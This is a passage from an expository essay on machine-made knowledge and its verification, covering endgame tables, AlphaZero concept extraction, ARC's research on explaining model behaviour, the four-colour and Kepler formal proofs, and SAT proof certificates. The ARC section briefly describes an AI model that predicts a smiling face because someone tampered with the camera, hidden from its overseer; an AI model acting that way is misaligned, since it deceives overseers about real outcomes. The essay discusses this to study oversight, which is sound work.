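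The respondent who listed more phases doubted that they were real: "we 'invent' phases and short manoeuvres, but are they really there?" The manoeuvres this respondent noted were all ones they knew from earlier play. They said that the computer might also have used new ones, and that they might have missed these because they were new. They could see no pattern that would help a player put the manoeuvres in the right order, and suspected that none existed.

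This respondent had still learned from the table that the queen wins unless Black reaches a fortress called the Lolli position, or perhaps one of a few related ones. Nobody had been sure of this before. A player who knows it will try to win positions they might once have given up as drawn, and they don't have to find the shortest win.

The same project also tried to have a program invent the missing concepts. Stephen Muggleton's program CIGOL looked for general rules in examples and asked its user to approve them. In one session the task was to recognise illegal positions with two kings and a white rook. The user entered two positions that are illegal because the kings stand next to each other, first with the kings on c4 and d5 and then with the kings on c5 and d6. CIGOL first proposed that every position with the kings on those files and the rook on the same square as before was illegal.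 The user rejected this rule. CIGOL then proposed a new relation that holds between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and the user named it "adjacent".

Asking the user to name or reject each new concept keeps the rules readable. But the user may reject a correct concept because it matches nothing they know, and those may be the concepts that matter for the hardest endgames. The experiment did not test this, because everyone already knew a short explanation of which positions are illegal.

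### Concepts from AlphaZero

Researchers have had more success with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search then explores the most promising lines. Unlike a table, the network has to handle positions it has never seen, so it may contain general ideas that people could learn.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such ideas in the network's activations, the numbers that it computes while it processes a position. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. They took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a line that it rated lower, and recorded the activations $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ at each step *t* of the two lines. Then they looked for a non-zero vector *v* that solves this problem:

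$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the other at every step. For plans that avoid something, Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, pushes most entries to zero and so keeps the concept simple. They used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because they hoped to find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late.

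They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions for a concept and tested whether it chose the same moves as the full version in new examples. As a comparison, they trained the earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Novelty.** They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and tested which set of activations could better reconstruct the concept's vector. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games did better, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

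Fewer than 2% of candidates survived both filters. The novelty filter measures what occurs in human games, so it can also let through an idea that players understand but rarely use.

Four grandmasters took the test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first attempted four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main lines, and afterward attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

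| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Each of them improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues compared the network's progress with training on random positions, but describe no similar comparison for the grandmasters. Players who had studied a dozen unrelated AlphaZero moves might also have improved, for example by learning to distrust the most natural move.

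The players' comments are better evidence that some of them understood the ideas. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero's line was to play it to g5 first, provoke Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreat to e3. After seeing this line, the grandmaster explained that the pawn on h6 weakened Black's plan and gave White a target for a pawn attack. This player found none of AlphaZero's four moves for the concept before the training and two of the four afterwards. With another concept, a grandmaster found the right move in an early puzzle but missed it in a later one.

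So the bishop's detour did have a short reason, and a strong player could understand it after seeing an example. We can't infer from this result what share of AlphaZero's moves have such reasons, because Schut and colleagues chose the concepts because they were teachable.

### Explanations too large for a person

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, looks for explanations that a computer can use even if no person can read them. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes an AI model that often predicts that a smiling face will appear on a camera. The model may expect a person to stand in front of the camera, or someone to tamper with the camera so that it shows a picture of a face. An overseer who sees only the prediction can't tell these cases apart.

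ARC's plan has three steps. The first is to define an explanation precisely, as a "heuristic argument" that makes a conclusion probable but need not prove it. The second is to find explanations specific enough to distinguish a real face from a tampered camera. The third is to check whether a new instance of the behaviour happens for the reason the explanation gives. An overseer could then flag a prediction of a smiling face if the prediction has some other cause.

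ARC is most worried about the second step. One hope is that an explanation need not be larger than the model it explains. An explanation of GPT-3, a language model, would then need at most 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3 itself. No person could understand an explanation that large, but a computer might be able to search for it while training the model.

ARC itself gives a counterexample to this simple version of the idea. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. The explanation of some regularity on the grid might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules. With larger patterns, the difference can be arbitrarily large. Chess is similar, since its rules fit on half a page but explaining a regularity in the game can take more space than that.

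ARC replies that a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it appears often enough. A search for such patterns that uses as much computation as running the grid should therefore find them about as quickly as they appear. This is plausible for patterns that arise by chance, but ARC had neither a strong argument that the search works in every case nor a convincing counterexample. If the search for explanations is too hard, a computer might also have no efficient way to distinguish good actions from bad ones, even if people could supply perfect labels for its training.

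### The no-coincidence conjecture

Searching for an explanation makes sense only if one exists. The organisation later proposed the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which holds roughly that a sufficiently surprising property of a circuit always has a short explanation that a computer can check. The precise version is about reversible circuits with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. The property is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

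A random circuit would almost never have this property. If *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a chance of about 1 in 1,000 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. A random circuit should therefore have about 1,000 such cases, and the chance of it having none is below 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰. According to the conjecture, there is a fast checker that takes a circuit and some advice of length at most polynomial in the circuit's size. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the checker accept, while for at least 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

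The advice is weaker than a proof because the checker may accept circuits that lack the property, so an overseer who needs certainty could not rely on it.

If P = NP, the conjecture is true, because a fast program could then test the property without any advice. Refuting the conjecture would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which is an open question. A refutation that assumes P ≠ NP, or something stronger, would not have to settle that question.

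Even if the conjecture is true, it does not imply that a single best chess move has a short explanation. It covers only one property of one kind of circuit, and the idea behind it applies only to facts that would be very unlikely by chance. A position with just one winning move is not that unlikely. If a player has 30 legal moves and each independently has a 1 in 30 chance of winning, exactly one wins about 37% of the time. The advice may also grow with the size of the circuit, so it can be far too long for a person to read.

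A pattern that runs through a whole table is a better candidate for an explanation than a single move. For example, two bishops beat a knight from almost every position, although players had long believed otherwise. That result may well have a general reason, even if many of the individual moves in Roycroft's fourth phase have none.

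## The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture: from referees to proof assistants

In July 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Part of the proof was a computer search too long for anyone to read, so mathematicians had to decide whether to accept the theorem without following all of its proof. They faced the same decision in 1998, when Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which dates from 1611 and says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In both cases people first tried to check the proof by reading it, and a formal proof came later.

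### How the four-colour proof works

If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken drew up a list of configurations, which are small groups of neighbouring regions. They proved that the list is unavoidable, meaning that a smallest counterexample must contain at least one of the configurations. They also proved that every configuration is reducible, meaning that a smallest counterexample cannot contain it. Together, these two results show that no counterexample exists.

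The approach goes back to Alfred Kempe, who published a mistaken proof in 1879. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three regions meet at every corner. If such a map has *N* corners, *E* borders and *F* regions, Euler's formula says that *N* − *E* + *F* = 2. Three borders meet at each corner and each border has two ends, so 3*N* = 2*E*. The average number of sides of a region is then

$$\frac{2E}{F} = 6 - \frac{12}{F}$$

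This is less than six, so some region has two, three, four or five sides. A three-sided region is reducible. If we erase one of its borders, the map becomes smaller and therefore has a four-colouring. When we put the border back, the three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the region.

Kempe thought he could also free a colour for a five-sided region. He used chains, which are connected groups of regions in only two colours. Swapping the two colours within a chain never creates a clash. Kempe needed two swaps, but the first can break up the chain needed for the second, and nobody noticed this for ten years.

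Appel and Haken replaced the five-sided region with many larger configurations. To prove that their list was unavoidable, they gave each region a charge of 6 minus its number of sides. The charges on a map always add up to 12. They then moved charge between regions according to 487 rules. This left the total unchanged, so some region had to end up with a positive charge. They went through about 10,000 possible neighbourhoods of such a region by hand, looking in each for a configuration from the list.

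The computer tested configurations for reducibility. In the simplest version of the test, every colouring of the ring of regions around a configuration must either extend to the regions inside or turn into one that does after some chain swaps. The published list had 1,482 configurations, and the largest rings had 14 regions. The work used about 1,200 hours of computer time, and Appel and Haken estimated that one person would need five years of 40-hour weeks to check the output for one of the harder configurations.

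### Mistakes in the part people could read

The known mistakes in the four-colour proof were mostly in the work done by hand, although many critics worried about the computer. Before the announcement, Appel's daughter Laurel checked 700 pages of the handwork and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty, and repairing the rest took five days. In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, found another mistake that took Haken two weeks to fix. Haken thought the easy repairs showed that the proof was stable, since another configuration could always replace a faulty one. That is a good reason to believe the theorem, but it does not show that the published list of configurations was free of errors.

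Robertson, Sanders and colleagues wrote in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997) that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of the handwork. In 1993 they tried to read the proof, soon gave up, and spent a year constructing their own by the same general method. Their proof needed only 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving charge. They also made it more reliable by giving the computer more of the work. They wrote out the proof of unavoidability so that a computer could check it in a few minutes, though a patient person could still check it in a few months.

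John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had proposed going further in his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986). He suggested running a single program once and proving that the theorem is true if the program outputs "yes". A proof-checking program could check that proof too.

### What Gonthier's formal proof removed

Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research completed a proof of this kind in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq. In *Formal Proof* (2008), he explains that running the older programs again may reveal a hardware fault, but it repeats any mistake the programmer made. In 2000 he had verified part of the code by Robertson and colleagues, but he then had to ask whether his specification of that code was correct. He concluded that he had to formalise the whole theorem.

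Gonthier wrote a reducibility test in Coq's own language, so that he could run it inside Coq, and proved that any configuration that passes it is reducible. For a ring of 14 regions, the test covers about 20 million cases, but the proof that a particular configuration is reducible is two lines long. The first line applies the general theorem about the test, and the second has Coq compute the answer. This part of the project took a few months of part-time work. The graph theory, where mathematicians normally rely on pictures, took a few years.

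Gonthier also made the final statement easier to check. His first version was about "hypermaps", which describe a map by three functions, and a sceptic would have had to understand definitions in 5,000 lines of combinatorics. He therefore proved a second version about regions in the ordinary plane. Its statement depends on about 40 lines of basic topology and 100 lines that describe the real numbers.

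Those lines still need careful reading. Gonthier calls two regions adjacent if their boundaries share a point that is not a corner, and a corner is a point where at least three regions meet. If corners counted as shared borders, the theorem would be false, because a pie cut into five slices would need five colours.

In Gonthier's *The Four Colour Theorem*, a person needs to review only the statement of the theorem, and Coq checks the remaining 99.8%. Readers therefore no longer have to trust the work done by hand, the older C programs or the C compiler. They still have to trust the statement, Coq's kernel (including the part that runs large calculations) and the computer.

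### The Kepler conjecture and its exhausted referees

Hales and Ferguson first reduced a problem about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its near neighbours. They described the arrangement of the neighbours with a graph, a set of points joined by lines. A program listed about 5,000 "tame" graphs, which include every graph that a counterexample could produce. Other programs then ruled out counterexamples for each graph.

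Most of this work consisted of showing that a system of inequalities has no solution. The programs replaced complicated expressions with new variables to obtain linear programs, which contain only sums of multiples of the variables. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, give a small example:

$$x - 1.42y \le 3.15, \qquad x + y \le 6, \qquad x \ge 5, \qquad y \ge 0$$

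If we multiply the second inequality by 1.42 and add it to the first, *y* disappears and we get 2.42*x* ≤ 11.67. So *x* is less than 4.83, which contradicts *x* ≥ 5. The multipliers 1 and 1.42 are a certificate. A checker only has to multiply and add to verify it, although a large and imprecise program may have found the multipliers.

The proof also needed about a thousand inequalities with square roots and trigonometric functions, in up to six variables. For these, the programs used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. Suppose we want to prove that *x* − arctan *x* is positive whenever *x* lies between 1 and 2. Putting in the ranges of the two terms separately gives a result between −0.11 and 1.22, which doesn't prove the inequality because the range includes negative numbers. A better method starts at the midpoint, *x* = 1.5, where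 the expression is at least 0.517. Bounds on its slope and curvature show that it changes by at most 0.409 on the way to either end, so it stays above 0.1. For harder inequalities, the program divides the domain into many small boxes and repeats the calculation in each.

The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees for Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, when most journals use one to three. They had reason to be careful, because Wu-Yi Hsiang had published a proof of the conjecture in 1993 that most mathematicians rejected. The referees held seminars for several years, reconstructed the reasoning and tested parts of the proof for consistency, but they could not inspect its three gigabytes of programs and data. In 2002 the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that the referees, who had found no errors, were 99% certain the proof was correct. The editor, Robert MacPherson,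 told Hales that the referees could not certify the proof and never would, because they had "run out of energy". The proof appeared in full only in 2006, without complete certification.

The 99% figure expressed the referees' confidence, not a measured error rate. They had examined some parts much less closely than others. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) reports that the referees took only "a passing glance" at the 2,000 lines of Java that listed the graphs. Hales had written over 50,000 lines of code, and Ferguson 137,000, with much duplication. Robertson and colleagues' programs for the four-colour theorem had fewer than 3,000 lines. Some calculations that the text relied on were hard even to find in the Kepler code.

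### Flyspeck

Hales started the Flyspeck project in January 2003 to get around the referees. He estimated that it would take 20 years of work by one person, and that turned out to be about right, although the team shared the work and finished in eleven years. The Flyspeck team announced the formal proof on 10 August 2014. It had four parts:

| Part | What the team proved | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
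| Main text | The conjecture follows from the three computer calculations | About 5 hours |
| Graphs | A list of 18,762 graphs contains every tame graph | Less than a day |
| Linear programs | All 43,078 have no solution | About 15 hours |
| Other inequalities | Nearly a thousand inequalities hold, split into more than 23,000 pieces | About 5,000 processor-hours |

The inequalities took so long to check because the proof assistant HOL Light did all the arithmetic by applying rules of logic instead of using the processor's fast but approximate arithmetic. A second run at Radboud University in the Netherlands gave identical results.

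The team found errors in both the text and the code. The most serious was an incomplete argument in a part of the text called the main estimate, which took about 13 pages to repair. They also corrected hundreds of small errors. The Java program had a bug in a shortcut for symmetrical cases. The original calculation had never triggered it, but it caused the team to miss two graphs in an early draft of the new proof. So the referees had accepted a true theorem with a partly faulty proof.

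Flyspeck certified Hales's rewritten proof rather than the 1998 original. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that a more precise version of the old text grew to nearly 600 pages. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to divide up space, which made the text much shorter but required more computation. This tradeoff might have been bad for a human reader, but it suited a proof assistant.

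### Do such proofs make mathematics empirical?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem had changed the meaning of "proof". Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could check all of it. Nobody could do this for the reducibility calculations, so people believed the theorem partly because of evidence that computers are reliable. Tymoczko imagined Martians who accept results on the word of a brilliant mathematician named Simon, and he saw little difference in kind between "Simon says" and "by computer". Later writers compared the calculation with an experiment, and Secco and Pereira (2017) discuss how those writers drew on Wittgenstein's distinction between experiments and proofs.

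Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that mathematics had always relied on such evidence. Anyone who accepts a calculation, even long multiplication on paper, assumes that the method is sound, that the program carries out the method, that the person or machine follows the program, and that the reported result is the one they got.

Gonthier formally proved that his method was sound and that his program carried it out, so a sceptic no longer has to take either on trust. But the sceptic still relies on a physical computer to run Coq correctly and report the result. Tymoczko was therefore right that some empirical trust remains, and formalisation has not made the calculations surveyable. It has mainly reduced the risk of programming errors, which are harder to catch by rerunning the program than hardware faults are.

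The history gives less support to the idea that a readable argument is safer. Haken and Schmidt had to deal with mistakes in the part of the four-colour proof done by hand, and the worst gap in the Kepler proof was in the text. On the other hand, Detlefsen and Luker's comparison with ordinary arithmetic understates the importance of length, since anyone can repeat a multiplication but twelve experts could not finish checking Hales's proof.

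Tyler Burge gave a different reply in 1998. He argued that people are entitled to accept what a seemingly rational source tells them, unless they have a reason for doubt. They need their eyes to read a computer's output, but what they see need not be part of their justification. On this view, a person can know a theorem a priori, without relying on experience as evidence, even if a computer proved it. Burge's argument fits mathematicians who use the four-colour theorem without having studied its proof. It is less useful to a referee, whose job is to look for reasons for doubt. Hsiang's failed attempt had already supplied one.

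### Belief as a social process

Also in 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a proof by discussing it, teaching it, simplifying it and using it in other work, and that they find errors along the way. Formal proofs that programs are correct are so long and dull that nobody wants to do any of this. The three concluded that people could not come to believe such proofs in the same way.

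Lipton's own belief in the four-colour theorem illustrates the social process. In *the four color theorem* (2009), he writes that he tends to think Appel and Haken's proof is correct, though not from "any first hand knowledge". He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming and told him about it. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians in general tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, because nobody can check every result they use.

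The social process improved both proofs. Robertson and colleagues simplified the first, and Marchal's idea transformed the second. But Kempe's mistake went unnoticed for ten years, and the process failed when the Kepler referees became exhausted. People then accepted the Flyspeck proof even though nobody would want to read its half a million lines of code. People in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh still worked on it together, and outsiders reran the checks. None of them had to follow every argument, a possibility that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had not allowed for.

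Their argument is stronger as a claim about understanding. The mathematician William Thurston thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof came from a desire to understand it and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. John D. Cook notes in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026) that no proof has yet let a reader see why four colours are enough. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) gives a new proof, but it also depends on a computer, for example to find the most charge that can cross a single edge.

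### The overseer's new job

A referee of the original Kepler proof had to follow 300 pages and judge the code. An overseer of the formal proof starts with its final statement, which is short enough to give in full. It describes a packing of balls of radius 1 by the set *V* of their centres, any two of which are at least 2 apart. For every packing there is a constant *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1,

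$$\text{number of centres within distance } r \text{ of the origin} \;\le\; \frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2$$

A ball of radius *r* has *r*³ times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so dividing by *r*³ shows that the density is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, ignoring balls that stick out at the edge. As *r* grows, this bound approaches π/√18 (about 0.74), the density of the pyramid. The team left volume out of the statement to keep it simple. They also proved basic facts about the symbols in the statement, such as that the square root of a non-negative number, multiplied by itself, equals that number.

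The overseer must also run the proof, check that nobody has added an axiom, and examine the proof assistant. HOL Light's kernel has only a few hundred lines, and the team replayed the main part of the proof in a second system, HOL Zero. Mark Adams, who worked on the audit, wanted auditors to "assume malicious intent" instead of arguing that an innocent error is unlikely. Someone under pressure to finish might exploit a flaw in the software, or change how it displays a formula so that a false theorem looks right. Hales and colleagues thought any trained user of the two proof assistants could do most of this work without being an expert on sphere packing.

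Flyspeck still had a weak point that an auditor needed to examine. Tobias Nipkow and Gertrud Bauer had used another proof assistant, Isabelle, to prove that the list of graphs was complete. The team translated the statement of that theorem into HOL Light by hand and assumed it there without proof. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". Experiments by Alexey Solovyev, the project's chief programmer, suggest that HOL Light could itself check the list in about 3,000 hours.

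## Boolean Pythagorean triples: certificates for an exhaustive search

Hales and his colleagues spent eleven years turning a human-written argument into a formal proof. In 2016 a computer settled an open question about whole numbers with no human argument to start from, writing a proof as it searched.

Three positive whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, as 3, 4 and 5 do. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a 100-dollar prize for settling whether all the positive whole numbers can be split into two sets so that neither contains such a triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that no such split exists. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split this way, but adding 7,825 makes it impossible. The longest split known before then reached 7,664, and nobody knew whether there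 was a limit.

Suppose we colour one set red and the other blue. A colouring of the first 7,824 numbers takes one bit per number, or 978 bytes, and a program can check it against every triple in a second. Nobody knows of any short evidence that the first 7,825 numbers can't be coloured this way. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ colourings, and the proof that none of them works takes up almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times the size of the 978-byte colouring.

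The last step of the argument is short. In every valid colouring of the first 7,824 numbers, 5,180 and 5,865 have the same colour. They form a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 needs the other colour. But 625 and 7,800 both have that other colour and also form a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't have either colour. A person can follow this step but can't use it to judge the result, because only the solver's search supports the claims about the colours of those four numbers.

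### From numbers to clauses

Heule and colleagues gave the problem to SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold at once. Each clause joins some variables or negated variables, known as literals, with "or". Here the variable $x_5$ is true if 5 is red and false if 5 is blue, and the triple 3, 4, 5 gives two clauses:

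$$(x_3 \lor x_4 \lor x_5) \land (\lnot x_3 \lor \lnot x_4 \lor \lnot x_5)$$

The first clause forbids an all-blue triple and the second an all-red one. The formula for 7,825 has 6,494 variables and 18,944 clauses.

Two simplifications made the formula smaller. If a number belongs to only one triple, the program can drop that triple, because it can colour all the other numbers first and then choose a colour for that number so that the triple isn't all one colour. Repeating this step left 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. The program then fixed 2,520 as red. If any valid colouring exists, there is one with 2,520 red, because swapping the two colours in a valid colouring gives another valid colouring.

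### A refutation by hand

Solvers and checkers both rely on unit propagation, the rule that if all the literals in a clause are false except one, the remaining literal must be true. To check a new clause, the checker assumes that all its literals are false and applies this rule repeatedly. If this leads to a contradiction, the new clause follows from the earlier ones.

The first four clauses below have no solution, and two further lines prove it:

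| Line | Clause | Lines used | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* or *b* | | Given |
| 2 | *a* or not *b* | | Given |
| 3 | not *a* or *b* | | Given |
| 4 | not *a* or not *b* | | Given |
| 5 | *a* | 1, 2 | If *a* were false, line 1 would make *b* true and line 2 would make *b* false |
| 6 | (empty) | 5, 3, 4 | Since *a* is true, line 3 makes *b* true and line 4 makes *b* false |

An empty clause contains nothing that could be true, so a formula from which it follows has no solution.

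A DRAT proof would contain only the clauses added in lines 5 and 6, and the checker would have to find which earlier lines produce the contradiction. The later LRAT format also includes the third column, so the checker only has to follow the listed lines in order.

DRAT also allows some clauses that don't follow from the formula, such as the one that makes 2,520 red. Suppose a new clause *C* contains the literal *x*. For every existing clause *D* that contains "not *x*", the checker combines *C* with the rest of *D* and tests by propagation whether the combined clause follows from the formula. It accepts *C* if every combined clause passes this test.

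This rule is safe because it never removes the last solution. If a solution violates *C*, making *x* true satisfies *C*. This change could only break a clause that contains "not *x*", but the test guarantees that each of those has another true literal. For example, the formula "*a* or *b*" does not imply *a*, because *b* alone could be true, but a proof may still add *a* because no clause contains "not *a*". Proofs can also delete clauses, which saves the checker time and can never make a solvable formula unsolvable.

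### A million cases and 200 terabytes

One solver working on the whole formula would have taken far too long, so a first program split the problem into exactly a million cases. Each case fixed the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers. To choose the next number to fix, the program tried both colours and estimated how much each would simplify the formula. It later split every case again, producing billions of smaller ones in total.

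A second program solved the cases by conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). A CDCL solver guesses a variable's value, propagates the consequences, and repeats until it reaches a contradiction. It then works out which guesses caused the contradiction and adds a clause that forbids that combination. These learned clauses are also the lines of the proof, so the solver can produce a proof by logging them.

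The programs joined the million proofs by adding to every learned clause the alternative that one of its case's assumptions is false. A further proof showed that the cases cover every possible colouring. Without it, an undetected bug in the splitting program could have left out a case that had a solution.

With the splitting program's original settings, splitting and solving together would have taken an estimated 300,000 processor-hours. Heule and colleagues adjusted some of the numerical settings by hand and cut the total to about 35,000, or two days on 800 cores. They described these settings as "magic" constants and offered no theory of why they work. An overseer doesn't need one, because bad settings would have wasted time but could not have made a false proof pass.

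Checking the proof also took a lot of computation, about 16,000 processor-hours in total. The average case took 61 seconds to check, compared with 48 to solve and 79 to split. The proof still filled 14 terabytes after compression, which was too large to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte record of how they had split the cases. This record mainly saves checkers the work of splitting the cases again. They must still regenerate the proof from it, which takes about 13,000 processor-hours, so the whole check takes 29,000, compared with 35,000 for the original search.

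### Small checkers for untrusted solvers

Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues described the general approach in their 2011 survey *Certifying Algorithms*. A certifying algorithm gives a certificate with every answer. Suppose a program must decide whether the points of a network can be coloured red and blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If the answer is yes, the program supplies the colouring. If the answer is no, it supplies a closed loop with an odd number of points, which makes such a colouring impossible. Both answers have short certificates, unlike in the Pythagorean problem.

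Mehlhorn had learned the value of certificates from a mistake. He and Stefan Näher maintained a library of algorithms that included a test of whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. A user sent them a network that the test had wrongly rejected, along with a drawing of it without crossings. A later version of the program returned either a drawing without crossings or one of the known obstacles to making one.

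SAT solvers need this treatment because they are long programs that their developers constantly tune for speed. In 2010 Robert Brummayer, Florian Lonsing and Armin Biere tested solvers on large numbers of random formulas and found crashes, false solutions and wrong verdicts. Anyone can catch a wrong "satisfiable" verdict by testing the solution, but a wrong "unsatisfiable" verdict looks the same as a correct one unless the solver supplies a proof.

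The first DRAT checkers were complicated because they had to search for the relevant clauses quickly. In 2017 Luís Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues introduced the LRAT format, which moves this search to a separate converter, along with checkers they had proved correct in the proof assistants Coq and ACL2. The converter takes a DRAT proof and fills in the line numbers of the relevant clauses. Nobody has to trust the converter, since the verified checker rejects the proof if a line number is wrong. In the same year Peter Lammich built a checker for a related format, verified it in Isabelle, and found that it ran faster than the standard unverified one.

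Even a perfect proof checker can't detect that a formula misstates the problem. Heule and colleagues generated their formula with 19 lines of C, which is short enough for a person to read. If the program had left out a triple, the formula would have been easier to satisfy, so the proof of impossibility would still hold, but if it had included three numbers that aren't a triple, the proof might have ruled out valid colourings. A missing triple could undermine the claim that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured, but an overseer can check that colouring directly against the equation a² + b² = c², without using the formula.

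Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later removed most of the remaining need to trust the encoding. They stated the problem about whole numbers in Coq, proved that the formula expresses it, proved that the simplifications were sound, and checked the refutation with a verified program. A person still has to read the definitions of a Pythagorean triple and of a split, but these are much easier to read than the encoder.

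### Lessons from the solver competitions

The SAT Competition, where developers compare their solvers, introduced a track with compulsory proofs in 2013 and later extended the rule to its main track. Before that, the organisers could detect a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer only if they knew a solution or another solver found one, and two solvers could agree on the same wrong answer.

Most developers could log proofs without slowing their solvers much, because clause learning produces them with almost no extra computation. But the rule discouraged methods that reason in other ways. Suppose a problem requires that exactly one of *x* and *y* is true, exactly one of *y* and *z*, and exactly one of *x* and *z*. If true is 1 and false is 0, each condition is an equation, such as *x* + *y* = 1. When we add the three equations, every variable appears twice, so the left side is even, but the right side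 is 3, so the conditions can't all hold. A solver can handle thousands of such equations by elimination, as in school algebra, but translating the steps into clauses can make the proof far longer than the calculation. Stephan Gocht and Jakob Nordström wrote in 2021 that there was still no practical way to produce DRAT proofs for this kind of reasoning, and proposed a format based on inequalities instead.

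An overseer who insists on certificates may therefore get slower solvers until someone designs a suitable format. The competitions also revealed that the standard checker did not follow the definition of DRAT exactly. Adrián Rebola-Pardo and Biere pointed out in 2018 that the checker ignored some deletions and that solvers had been producing proofs that passed only because of this. Both versions of the format are sound, so the discrepancy had not let any false result through, but correct checkers for the two versions could disagree about the same file.

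### Schur number five and the fifth busy beaver

Heule soon applied the method to a larger search, the one for Schur number five. This is the largest *n* for which the numbers 1 to *n* can be coloured with five colours so that no colour contains a solution of *a* + *b* = *c*. With two colours, the answer is 4 and the proof takes a few lines. Because 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, 2 must differ in colour from both 1 and 4. So 1 and 4 share a colour, and since 1 + 3 = 4, 3 must have the same colour as 2. Then 5 can't have either colour, because 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 3 = 5.

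With five colours, the answer is 160. Heule's proof, announced in 2017, takes up two petabytes, ten times as much as the one for Pythagorean triples. A formally verified program checked all of it.

An exhaustive proof doesn't have to be a huge file. One example is the proof of the fifth busy beaver number, which is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) with five states and two symbols can take before it stops, starting from a blank tape. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a Coq proof that the number is 47,176,870, and published a full account in 2025. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines and shows for each one either that it stops within this limit or that it runs forever.

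Like Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem, this one runs verified programs inside the proof assistant. The collaborators wrote procedures that recognise common kinds of endless behaviour, proved them correct once, and used Coq to apply them to nearly all the machines. They wrote individual proofs for the few remaining machines. This approach works well when many cases fail for similar reasons. The learned clauses in the Pythagorean proof have no known pattern of this kind, and Heule and colleagues called such proofs "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

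### Long proofs of simple facts

The theorem may have a short explanation even though its proof takes up 200 terabytes. That size is the result of one kind of search, and solvers can produce enormous proofs of facts that a child can explain.

If 11 pigeons sit in 10 holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons. We can write the denial of this fact as a formula, with one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, 110 in all, and clauses saying that every pigeon has a hole and no two share one. The formula has no solution because 11 is more than 10, but a solver that works with clauses has no direct way of counting. The proof system called resolution has a single rule, which infers "*A* or *B*" from "*x* or *A*" and "not *x* or *B*". In 1985 Armin Haken showed that the shortest resolution proofs of the pigeonhole fact grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. Ordinary clause-learning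 solvers reason only in ways that resolution can, so the same lower bound applies to their proofs.

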